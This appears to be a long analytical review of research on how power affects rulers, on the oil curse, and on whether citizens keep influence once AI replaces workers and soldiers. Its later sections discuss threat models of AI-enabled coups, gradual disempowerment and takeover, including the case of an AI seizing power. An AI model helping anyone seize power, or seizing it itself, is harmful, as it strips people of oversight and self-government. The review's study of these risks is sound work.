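Galinsky's more famous experiment asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had been thinking about their own power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to them but backwards to anyone facing them. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found no clear effect. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 means that power made no difference. This result is compatible with a modest effect but isn't good evidence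 for one.

Another disputed finding concerns the difference between influence over others and freedom from their influence. A ruler with decisive power has both. An experiment published in 2009 suggested that both make people bolder but have opposite effects on stereotyping. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated the experiment with 295 people instead of 113 and found no effect on boldness. People with influence over others still stereotyped less than people who were free from others' influence, but the difference was much smaller, and neither group differed significantly from a control group. *Social and Personal Power*, a companion article, attributes the missing effect on boldness to a change in the instructions.

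Part of the problem may be that writing about power for a few minutes does not always make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in the first two, the standard tasks did not significantly change how powerful people felt.

The large synthesis by Sabey and colleagues cannot fully make up for these failures, because combining studies does not remove a bias that many of them share, such as journals' preference for positive results. Experiments in which leaders actually controlled other people's money are more trustworthy than those that asked participants to remember or imagine having power. The claim that power makes people more selfish therefore has better support than the claim that it stops them from understanding others.

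### From an hour to a lifetime

Unlike a dictator in his twentieth year, a student who controls three people's earnings for an hour risks nothing, has no enemies and has not had people flatter him and hide bad news from him for years. Any effect of power might grow over decades or fade as people get used to it, and short experiments cannot show which. But in one respect the experiment is closer to decisive power than most high offices are, because the followers could not refuse, complain or take revenge, and they never learned who their leader was.

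The most famous attempt to study power for longer was Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students acting as guards mistreated students acting as prisoners. Zimbardo stopped it after six days. Recordings and notes later showed that his team had encouraged the guards to be tough, so the experiment is poor evidence of what power alone does to people.

Holding a real position of power may also make people more careful. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results from 154 papers and found that feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than holding a powerful position did. A position made people bolder if it made them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them less bold. The direct effect may arise because managers have duties and superiors. If so, it could be much weaker for someone who answers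 to nobody.

*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, 2014) uses the wealth declarations required of candidates in Indian state elections to compare winners with runners-up, who had also wanted office. The winners' assets grew three to five percentage points a year faster, and ministers accounted for most of the difference. Existing differences between winners and runners-up are unlikely to explain this, particularly in close elections. But ministers also have far more valuable favours to sell, so the result shows that office gives people opportunities to enrich themselves, not necessarily that it changes them.

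David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, has argued that power does change the people who hold it. In 2009 he and a psychiatrist described a "hubris syndrome" of recklessness, excessive self-confidence and contempt for advice, which they thought leaders developed in office and usually lost after leaving. Their examples included Margaret Thatcher and George W. Bush. The description plausibly fits some leaders, but Owen chose and diagnosed his examples with hindsight, which makes it easy to mistake bold decisions that turned out badly for symptoms.

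### Is insecure power more dangerous?

Most leaders in Jon Maner and Nicole Mead's experiments, published in 2010, used their power to help their group. But leaders who strongly wanted to dominate others and had been told they might lose their position withheld useful information, excluded a talented member and kept a skilled one from influencing the group's work. In later experiments by Charleen Case and Maner, such leaders also tried to stop skilled subordinates from talking to one another or becoming friends. The Bolsheviks' ban on factions similarly restricted alliances among party members.

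Maner and Mead also found that this behaviour disappeared when the group was competing with another group. A leader may value a talented colleague more when there is an outside rival to beat. If that holds for governments, a group that had defeated all its foreign rivals but still had internal ones would be the most prone to this behaviour.

A leader can also feel insecure without facing a rival. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found in 2009 that people with power were more aggressive if they felt incompetent, and that boosting their self-esteem removed the effect. In 2012 Fast, Nir Halevy and Galinsky assigned 213 students a role described as either admired or menial, and let some of them choose tasks that a partner had to perform to enter a prize draw. Students with this power and a menial role chose the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, while those with power and an admired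 role treated their partners much better.

These findings give some support to the idea that complete security would improve a ruler, but they come from small studies of mild cruelty. In Bendahan's experiments, most of the leaders with the greatest power took extra money even though their positions were perfectly secure. A ruler who is safe may also not feel safe. Stalin's worst purge came in 1937 and 1938, years after he had beaten his main rivals in the party, and historians still disagree about how much he believed in the plots he was punishing. Data on dictatorships also suggest that repression rises as one man gains control, whereas we would expect it to fall if security reliably calmed rulers.

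### Do ruthless people get power more often?

Whether dishonest people seek public office seems to depend on the country, presumably because they go where cheating is profitable. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll a die 42 times and paid them according to the numbers they reported, so an improbably high total suggested cheating. Students with high totals were more likely to want government jobs. High totals on the same task also predicted misconduct among government nurses. Other researchers ran a similar test in Denmark, where there is little corruption, and found that the more honest students were more likely to want to work for the state.

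Evidence about heads of government is weaker, since few of them take personality tests. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used experts' ratings to compare 14 autocrats with 157 other politicians who had stood in elections. The autocrats scored higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and lower on agreeableness. But the experts knew how these men had governed, and may have inferred their personalities from their conduct. Even if the ratings are accurate, they cannot show whether the autocrats had these traits before they took power.

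Elections do not keep narcissistic people out of power either. Ashley Watts and colleagues had experts rate 42 American presidents and found them more narcissistic than the general public. Historians tended to rank the more narcissistic presidents higher, but those presidents were also more likely to behave unethically and to face impeachment attempts. Some traits that make leaders effective may therefore also make them dangerous, and voters can't easily choose the effectiveness without the danger.

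Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, applies the selection argument to people who might use AI to take over the world. People vary greatly in how moral they are, and someone willing to seize power for himself and a small group is probably much worse than average. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and a ruthless person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to seize power when the chance comes. About a third of those who seized it would then be ruthless. If five people drawn independently from those who seized power ruled together, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one was ruthless.

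Selection may also favour people with little respect for the law or other people's freedom, whether or not they are cruel. Davidson notes that whether someone seizes power depends more on this respect than on their long-term aims, so a kind person who was sure they knew best might do it too. This may be a more serious problem for shared government than selection for cruelty, because the people who would refuse to seize power are the ones most likely to accept being overruled.

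In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI. He argues that today's AI models seem kinder than most people because developers train them to be, whereas people can be sadistic or vengeful and may make disastrous mistakes. He accepts that if an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed. Critics commenting on the LessWrong version replied that such an AI could have goals nobody had predicted, and that hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out.

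He also gives a reason for hope about human rulers. Bad people often do harm as a means to an end, such as lying to get promoted or killing a rival before he can kill them. Someone who already ruled the world, and had technology that could provide almost anything, would have much less to gain from mistreating people, so he might behave better once his power was safe.

One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Conquerors sometimes had practical reasons to be kind too, because they needed other people's cooperation, and a ruler who could replace anyone with a machine would lose those reasons too. The commenter also doubted that abundance would satisfy a ruler, because people in rich countries keep wanting more long after meeting their basic needs. Another replied that most of what people want beyond physical comfort comes from other people, so a ruler would still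 want them around, though he might want them to fear him.

Both arguments concern what a ruler would do once he no longer had practical reasons to be cruel or kind, which depends on what he wants for its own sake. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because their leaders could gain almost nothing but money. Davidson's hope also concerns only how a ruler would treat people. A ruler might stop persecuting his opponents because they had become harmless, but still never let them win a vote.

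## What happens to shared government when rulers stop needing their people?

Even a ruler who is unwilling to lose a vote may accept defeat if he needs the people who defeated him. All rulers so far have needed soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials. These people can threaten to stop cooperating, which gives them some power over a ruler even where the law gives them none.

### How being needed gives people power

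In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, head of the German government. The army's leaders would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected ministers fled. But most senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and a general strike cut off much of Berlin's power and water. Kapp gave up after four days.

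Soldiers can be just as decisive. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators, and the next day much of the garrison joined the revolt. The tsar abdicated within a week.

Workers have sometimes used this kind of power to win a permanent share in government. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected votes for all men, and a general strike began. Within about a week, parliament had given every man over 25 a vote, though richer and better-educated men got two or three.

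The power of taxpayers is harder to demonstrate. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes a common account in which people in early modern England and France demanded representation because rulers were trying to tax them. He also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little sign of this in the region, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

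Being needed does not by itself give people power over their rulers. Caribbean sugar planters depended on slaves for almost everything they earned, and worked many of them to death. Refusing to work helps only if enough people can do it together and survive the punishment, and if the ruler can't easily replace them.

No government has ever managed entirely without its people. The nearest cases are governments that fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes, and governments whose armies no longer need huge numbers of recruits.

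### Governments that live off oil

A rentier state gets most of its money from rents, such as payments for oil, and little from taxing its people. In a widely used definition by Hazem Beblawi, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help produce it. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied heavily on local merchants for money. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made both governments less accountable to those merchants. Kuwait later had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

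Ross tested whether this was a general pattern, using data from 1971 to 1997 on 113 states, each scored from 0 to 10 for democracy. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. His model predicts that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. The table gives his predictions for a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year.

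| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Oil harms democracy less in richer countries because the same oil field is a smaller part of the economy. This fits the fact that oil has not visibly harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other crops did not. We would expect this difference if the harm comes from rulers having an income that few of their people help to produce, because farming employs many more people and usually brings governments less money.

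Ross found some support for three explanations of why oil might hinder democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces people's demands for a say in government. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that encourage democracy elsewhere. Only the first is directly about rulers not needing their people's taxes.

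### Is the oil curse real?

The weak point in Ross's study was that oil states differ from other states in many ways. Saudi Arabia might have remained an absolute monarchy even without oil. One way to deal with this is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison in a much larger challenge, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. They concluded that 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

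*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data to argue that the curse is real but recent. Most of the two centuries provide little evidence, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as prices rose sharply.

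From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high for countries without significant oil. It was five times as high when Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil states. They also objected to the count of 53 states because it had no comparison group. An oil state may have become slightly more democratic and still fallen far behind similar countries without oil.

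Ranjit Lall later used statistical estimates to fill in the missing values in Haber and Menaldo's data, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. The timing fits the theory well, since the same oil seems to have become harmful once rulers received the money themselves. But after 1980 democracy was spreading quickly through Latin America and Eastern Europe, and many of the biggest oil exporters were elsewhere, so geography could explain part of the gap in democratization between oil exporters and other countries.

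In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found a different effect in dictatorships between 1947 and 2007. When a dictatorship's oil income rose, another group of autocrats became less likely to replace it, but democracy became no less likely. Countries with more oil on average democratised less often, though that could reflect other lasting differences between them. Higher oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which may have kept officers content. If this is right, oil mainly protects a ruler from soldiers and colleagues, the people who have most often removed dictators.

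In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), the most sceptical recent review, Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is overwhelmingly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped new democracies elsewhere to last. They object that the small Gulf states exist as separate countries partly because of their oil. Similar sheikhdoms without oil were mostly absorbed by larger states, so the data contain no comparable states without oil. When they corrected for this, they found no evidence of a curse.

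*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning thinks this is because the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money. Venezuela has served as an example both of oil helping democracy and of oil harming it. Oil money helped to pay for four decades of democracy after 1958, and then helped Hugo Chávez to pay for the support he needed to dismantle it.

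Specialists still disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. There is fairly good evidence that oil has kept some autocrats in power, especially in the Gulf, but much weaker evidence that it destroys well-established democracies.

### Countries that were democratic first

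Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It now has a state investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its governments still leave office when they lose elections. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays comparing AI with oil, cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

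A country doesn't have to be rich for this to work. Botswana was one of the poorest places in the world when it held its first general election in 1965, two years before prospectors found diamonds at Orapa. By 1995 its mineral exports were worth 35 per cent of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data. One party won every election for almost 60 years, so it was hard to tell whether voters could remove it. In 2024 they voted it out, and the president conceded within days.

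But Norway is a less reassuring example for a world without work. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue. The rest comes largely from people and businesses who could withhold it, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, courts and army. Norway's voters kept control of a government that depended less on their taxes than before but still could not have run the country without their money and work.

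In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine tenths of residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, and the government can deport them if they strike. Both states still need labour, but they get most of it from people with no claim to a vote.

### Mass armies and the vote

Governments that ask millions of men to risk their lives may have to offer something in return. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, as von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a conference paper on automation and democracy. A vote is a more believable reward than a promise of money, as it is when rulers fear revolution.

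Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, and reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Nearly all men got the vote in 1909. To improve its chances in a 1917 election about conscription, Canada's government gave the vote to soldiers' female relatives and took it away from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries.

But many governments have raised huge armies without sharing power. Russia made military service compulsory in 1874 and elected no national parliament until 1906. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War under a government they had not chosen. Treisman found few cases of rulers sharing power to motivate people to fight. Wars also bring down governments, so a new electoral law after a war may result from defeat rather than a bargain with soldiers.

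In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain also took the vote from no one after it called up its last conscripts in 1960. People can evidently keep a right long after the reason for granting it has gone. But although both governments needed fewer soldiers, they still needed young people to pay taxes, work and volunteer for the army.

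### Could AI replace everyone at once?

An oil-rich dictator still needs police who will arrest people and engineers who will keep the power on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove even that dependence. Soldiers and officials have their own consciences and interests, so a ruler has to win and keep their loyalty. Obedient AI could be loyal to one person from the start. With enough of it, a future coup leader could ignore the kind of civil service resistance and general strike that defeated Kapp.

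The ruler could later replace the allies who helped him to power, which would remove the restraint that colleagues have placed on dictators. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be this obedient to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law. It worries that leaders will demand exceptions, particularly in a military emergency, and that others will give in. This scenario would also require far more capable AI than existed when the report came out in April 2025, and governments would have to put that AI in charge of important work.

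*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their power through competition, without a coup. A company that keeps human workers when AI is cheaper loses business, and a state that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, and public services may improve. But the government comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes, and its police and army contain fewer people who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws and carry them out.

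People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose human work produces 60 of every 100 units in an economy, close to labour's long-run share of American GDP, and the government taxes all production equally. A complete general strike would cost the government 60 per cent of its revenue. If machines' output then grows tenfold, from 40 units to 400, total output rises to 460. People still produce 60 units, but the same strike would now cost the government only 13 per cent of its revenue.

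Drago and Laine call their version of this argument the intelligence curse. They think governments and companies invest in people mainly because people pay taxes, earn them profits or threaten their power. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools, as some oil states already have. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run it.

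If Smith and Waldner are right, most oil states do not suffer from the resource curse, and the comparison with oil is weaker than Drago and Laine assume. This is only partly reassuring, because Mexico and Indonesia, which became democracies despite their oil, had governments that still needed millions of workers, soldiers and officials. Their histories don't show what a government that needed none of these people would do.

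Von Knebel considers a wider range of theories and asks how each would fare if AI automated most work.

| Possible reason democracy spread or lasted | What automation might do |
|---|---|
| Wealth became more equal and easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from voters | Increase growth but concentrate wealth |
| Governments needed large armies | Replace many soldiers with machines |
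| Employers needed educated workers | Reduce the need for them |
| Democracies innovated more, though studies disagree | Let AI innovate under any government |
| Democracies fought more effectively | Make soldiers' loyalty matter less |
| Dictatorships could not process enough information | Help them to do it centrally |

He thinks the last of these advantages is the most likely to disappear. His conclusions are only as good as the theories behind them, which leave out the mistakes that led many rulers to lose power. But automation could also weaken the crowds, soldiers and rival politicians who took advantage of those mistakes.

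### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In them, each change makes the next one easier, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do, perhaps long before AI can do it, and that strikes, new parties or changes in the law could slow or reverse the process.

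David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects protests. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work, they would have so much time to protest that governments would feel they had to restrict protests. Governments would also have less reason to let people move freely, because nobody would need to get to work. So conflict may not save people's influence if it comes too late. A general strike would be much more effective while most people still had jobs, and they could use it to demand protections that a government would find hard to withdraw.

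Duvenaud thinks that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Slaves in the Caribbean are a strong counterexample, since their labor was needed and they were still treated brutally. Their case also weakens the inference that life must get worse when people are no longer needed. How people are treated depends heavily on what rights they have and who enforces them.

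Voters in a democracy already have such rights, and nobody tests whether they still earn them. A party that wanted to end elections would have to break the law, probably while courts, opposition parties and many officials still opposed it. This may be why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil and young Americans kept the vote after the draft ended. But Kapp's coup failed because people acted on the law. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, voters would keep their legal power only if those systems obeyed the law when the head of government ordered them to break it.

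Pensioners are a more familiar example of people who keep power without working. They vote in large numbers, and politicians court them. Since the early 2010s, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, and have mostly done so. However, pensioners own property, have working children, and live among workers who expect to retire. Their influence is good evidence that a voter can keep power without being useful to the state, but weaker evidence that voters could keep it in a country where hardly anyone was useful.

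A last reason for hope is that AI could create so much wealth that sharing it would cost the rich little. If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, 1 per cent of its output would equal everything the country produces today. The rich might then have little reason to fear voters, as Dunning thinks happened in parts of Latin America. Wiblin also suggested that people would own the AI systems and receive the profits. Duvenaud accepted that this might work, but pointed out that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. He also thinks that a growing machine economy would eventually compete with people for land and energy, so keeping people comfortable might become expensive.

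Even if it did, rulers could share money without sharing decisions. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent more on their people because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos, who came to power during a rebellion, gave Omanis hospitals, schools and an elected council. The council could not remove him, and he ruled until he died in 2020.

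## How far do the past cases apply to an actor controlling advanced AI?

Sultan Qaboos could ignore his elected council, but he was still mortal. Past rulers also needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, faced foreign rivals and enemies at home, and often lacked reliable information or enough money. Advanced AI might remove many of these limits. If it did, the past cases might overstate the harm an actor controlling it would do, because rulers did much of their harm out of fear, ignorance or greed. The cases might also overstate how much power that actor would share, because the same limits produced much of the power-sharing that did happen.

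### Five other limits on rulers

Foreign rivals have brought down some of the worst dictatorships. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it. She thinks the Soviet Union fell partly because it was competing with countries that visibly did better under a different system. A single world power would face neither danger. Rivals have also given rulers reasons to share power, as when Turkey and Taiwan needed American protection. Rivalry can also help rulers concentrate power, since wars give governments an excuse for emergency powers. But losing all foreign rivals would probably harm pluralism overall, because nobody outside could help the opposition.

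AI would remove rivals only if one actor got far enough ahead. Hadshar worries that even if several powers survived, they might stop competing. AI systems might one day be able to enforce agreements permanently, so the powers could divide up the available resources and each keep its share. She is not sure this will be technically possible. If it is, rulers could also solve Hobbes's problem by making unbreakable promises to obey a court or parliament, but they would choose which promises to make.

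A ruler's death has ended many dictatorships, or at least given the next ruler a chance to change course. Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death, and Soviet leaders gave up mass terror after Stalin's. If each new ruler has a one in ten chance of opening up the political system, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten successors will do so. Those chances would disappear if a ruler lived indefinitely, or if AI systems went on carrying out his instructions after he died. But succession also endangers pluralistic government where it already exists. If each successor has a one in ten chance of ending it, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. Ending succession would therefore help pluralism only if the last ruler already shared power, which few victors have done.

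Obedient AI could also free a ruler from the fear of overthrow. He might then persecute fewer people, but he would lose one of the main reasons rulers have had for sharing power.

Dictators often get bad information because people are afraid to disappoint them. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat deliveries within a year, and met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals. Production then collapsed. An AI adviser that could check the farms' records would have been harder to fool, and the people of the region would have been better off.

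The public's information might get worse, however. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will have to rely on AI to tell them what deserves attention. In a future United States she describes, parties use biased AI systems, run by big technology companies, to help choose candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Elections would then exist only formally. But she also thinks AI could help large numbers of people to coordinate, which citizens must do to keep a ruler within agreed limits. Better information therefore helps pluralism only if people outside the ruling group get it too.

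When resources were scarce, being generous meant giving up wealth. Russian nobles who freed their serfs, for example, would have lost much of their income. Advanced AI might remove that cost by making wealth abundant, but it cannot do the same for control over decisions. A ruler who gives nine other people an equal vote can no longer decide alone, even if all ten are rich.

### If a ruler stopped making mistakes

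Rulers' mistakes contributed to about three quarters of the democratisations Treisman studied, so excellent advice to rulers would probably make democratisation less likely. How much less likely depends on how many of those democratisations would not have happened without a mistake, and how many of the mistakes advice would have prevented.

Take 100 democratisations, 74 of which involved a mistake. If all 74 depended on the mistake and advice had prevented every mistake, only 26 would have happened. If only 37 depended on it and advice had prevented four fifths of those 37 mistakes, about 70 would still have happened.

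Good advice does not help a ruler who ignores it, as Louis-Philippe ignored Thiers. AI could more easily have prevented mistakes caused by bad information. Indira Gandhi and Augusto Pinochet seem to have expected to win the votes they lost, and an accurate forecast might have led them to look for a way to avoid those votes.

An AI that gives excellent advice might sometimes recommend sharing power. The ruling parties that Slater and Wong studied allowed free elections after a clear warning that they had begun to decline, and AI could give such a warning earlier. But it might also find a way to stop the decline, and most ruling parties would presumably prefer that to allowing free elections.

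If the opposition also had good advice, from AI as capable as the ruler's, it might make fewer mistakes and take better advantage of his. So a ruling group would be least likely to lose power through its mistakes if it kept the best systems for itself. Once it had decisive power, it would keep control even with terrible advice, so good advice matters most in the years before that, while a government or company is dominant but can still lose.

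### The debate about secure power

In 2026 two writers on the forum LessWrong debated how risky it would be if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. Both would rather nobody built such an AI, at least for now. But the more optimistic writer estimated a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person controlled it for as long as that person wanted. He put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and called these guesses unreliable.

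The optimist argued that no past ruler had secure power, since monarchs who lost their thrones risked torture and death for themselves and their families. He concluded that history shows how competing for power affects people, and that complete security might have nearly the opposite effect. His opponent replied that Leopold II was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, which suggests that rulers behave worse towards people who have less power to resist. The optimist attributed the horrors in the Congo to the rubber trade. His opponent also cited the early United States, which treated Native Americans terribly even though it did not need their labour. Settlers did want their land, however. Neither writer found a completely secure ruler who had nothing to gain from mistreating people, and there may never have been one.

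The optimist also thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. A ruler who could make everyone rich with a single order would need very little goodwill to give it. The optimist's opponent pointed out that rich societies could already prevent a great deal of homelessness and don't. This is a fair objection, but taxpayers notice the cost of preventing homelessness, and the optimist's argument is about a ruler who wouldn't notice the cost of making everyone rich.

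One commenter observed that people who are physically safe still care what others think of them, so a secure ruler might want to control opinion. The optimist accepted this concern but thought the easiest way to be admired would be to improve people's lives. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him, which need not be very harmful in itself. But it would end deliberation about the ruler's decisions, because nobody could sincerely argue that he was wrong.

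The next part of the argument is that a ruler would become a better person over decades or centuries of talking to an honest and extremely capable AI. He would hear his critics and would probably ask the AI whether they had a point. One commenter doubted this because people often examine their lives in response to something going wrong, and a comfortable ruler with endless entertainment might grow complacent and never feel the need. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one.

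Someone might rule for centuries without ever choosing something wiser, though the optimist finds this hard to believe. The ruler might make a different irreversible choice first. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that he asks the AI for help with serious moral reflection, and a 2 per cent chance that he asks it to change him in a way that ends any interest in reflecting. However long he lives, the chance that reflection comes first is only about one in three.

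Even a ruler who did reflect might not reach the conclusions the optimist expects. The optimist thinks most people would come to value everyone's freedom and wellbeing, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. The commenter thought this far too specific, since an AI might correctly tell a ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. The optimist replied that ordinary goodwill would be enough, without any change in the ruler's values. That reply makes his case depend less on moral progress and more on who takes power.

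MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that dictators such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were not random people who happened to gain total power. He also thinks someone with total power would be less likely to reflect well, because people usually examine their values when they have to deal with others. A ruler could create an AI to argue with him but could also switch it off.

The optimist's opponent expects rulers to want an AI that flatters them, as they have always wanted flattering advisers. The optimist replies that a superintelligence would not flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But he concedes that leaders tend to attract flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this could lead them to ask for it. A secure ruler may therefore have access to honest advice but not be influenced much by it.

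The optimist argues partly that the alternative would be worse, because if many people had AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, one of them might use it to destroy or conquer everyone else. Defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, or governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop people from building them, which would concentrate power again. His opponent thinks defences will improve too, so that one AI might cure a virus that another had designed. He also notes that India stopped having famines that killed millions once Indians governed themselves. That is good evidence for giving people power over their own government, but little evidence about whether they could safely have weapons of mass destruction.

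Even if the optimist is right about every step, a secure ruler might not share power. The optimist doubts that losing a say in government would make people's lives worse, because he thinks voters in a democracy have little real say anyway. A ruler who never let anyone overrule him could still meet the optimist's standard for a good outcome. The optimist does think it would be much better if a democratic process directed the people in control, but his estimate of 90 to 99 per cent does not depend on that.

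### Would anyone get that much power?

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives a bleaker argument that does not depend on the ruler's character. Liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and whoever controlled an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition. Suppose DARPA, the American military's research agency, built the first one and the project's head decided to seize power. The AI could defeat any troops the president sent to capture the data centres, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to give up control. Democracy would then survive only if the person in control allowed it, even though a democratic country had built the system.

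The essay suggests that slow progress might prevent this, but only if many people control AI at every stage and each new generation is too weak to defeat all the copies of the previous one. The best systems need enormous computers, and companies have little incentive to give these systems away. Spreading them widely would also make them easier for criminals to misuse.

A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thought the phrase "strong default" overstated the case, because dozens of serious actors in rival countries are developing AI. Perhaps none of them will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. This is a good reason for doubt, but its strength depends on how quickly AI improves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes one group of experts who think that AI that can automate AI research could make even a small lead impossible to close. The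 table shows how much of an advantage a three-month lead would give at different rates of progress.

| Time for AI capability to double | Leader's capability compared with a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

A country eight times as good at research would not be eight times as strong in war, and rivals might steal its discoveries. Another group of experts in the same paper expects AI to replace many workers without ever giving one actor the military technology to defeat everyone else.

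The commenter also pointed out that overwhelming military superiority was not enough for the United States to establish stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. These cases are strong evidence about countries that need human soldiers, local officials and support from voters at home, but they would be much weaker evidence about a country whose AI could do the work of the police and civil service.

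The commenter argued that nuclear weapons might also have seemed bound to produce a world dictatorship, and they didn't. But the early American arsenal never gave the United States decisive power over the Soviet Union. This precedent is a good reason not to assume that a new weapon will be decisive, though it doesn't show how a country would behave if one were.

The commenter's last objection is that people inside an organisation often resist an illegitimate seizure of power by leaking plans, sabotaging them or changing sides. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to bring back Sam Altman, which showed how much power staff can have. Staff might have much less power once AI did most of their work.

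Much therefore depends on what the first superintelligence is like. The commenter thinks an AI able to outproduce the United States is probably 5 to 15 years away, which would give democracies time to adapt. A data centre full of artificial geniuses might come sooner, but it would still need electricity and workers from the country around it. A government could cut off that electricity supply if officials recognised the danger in time and were willing to act.

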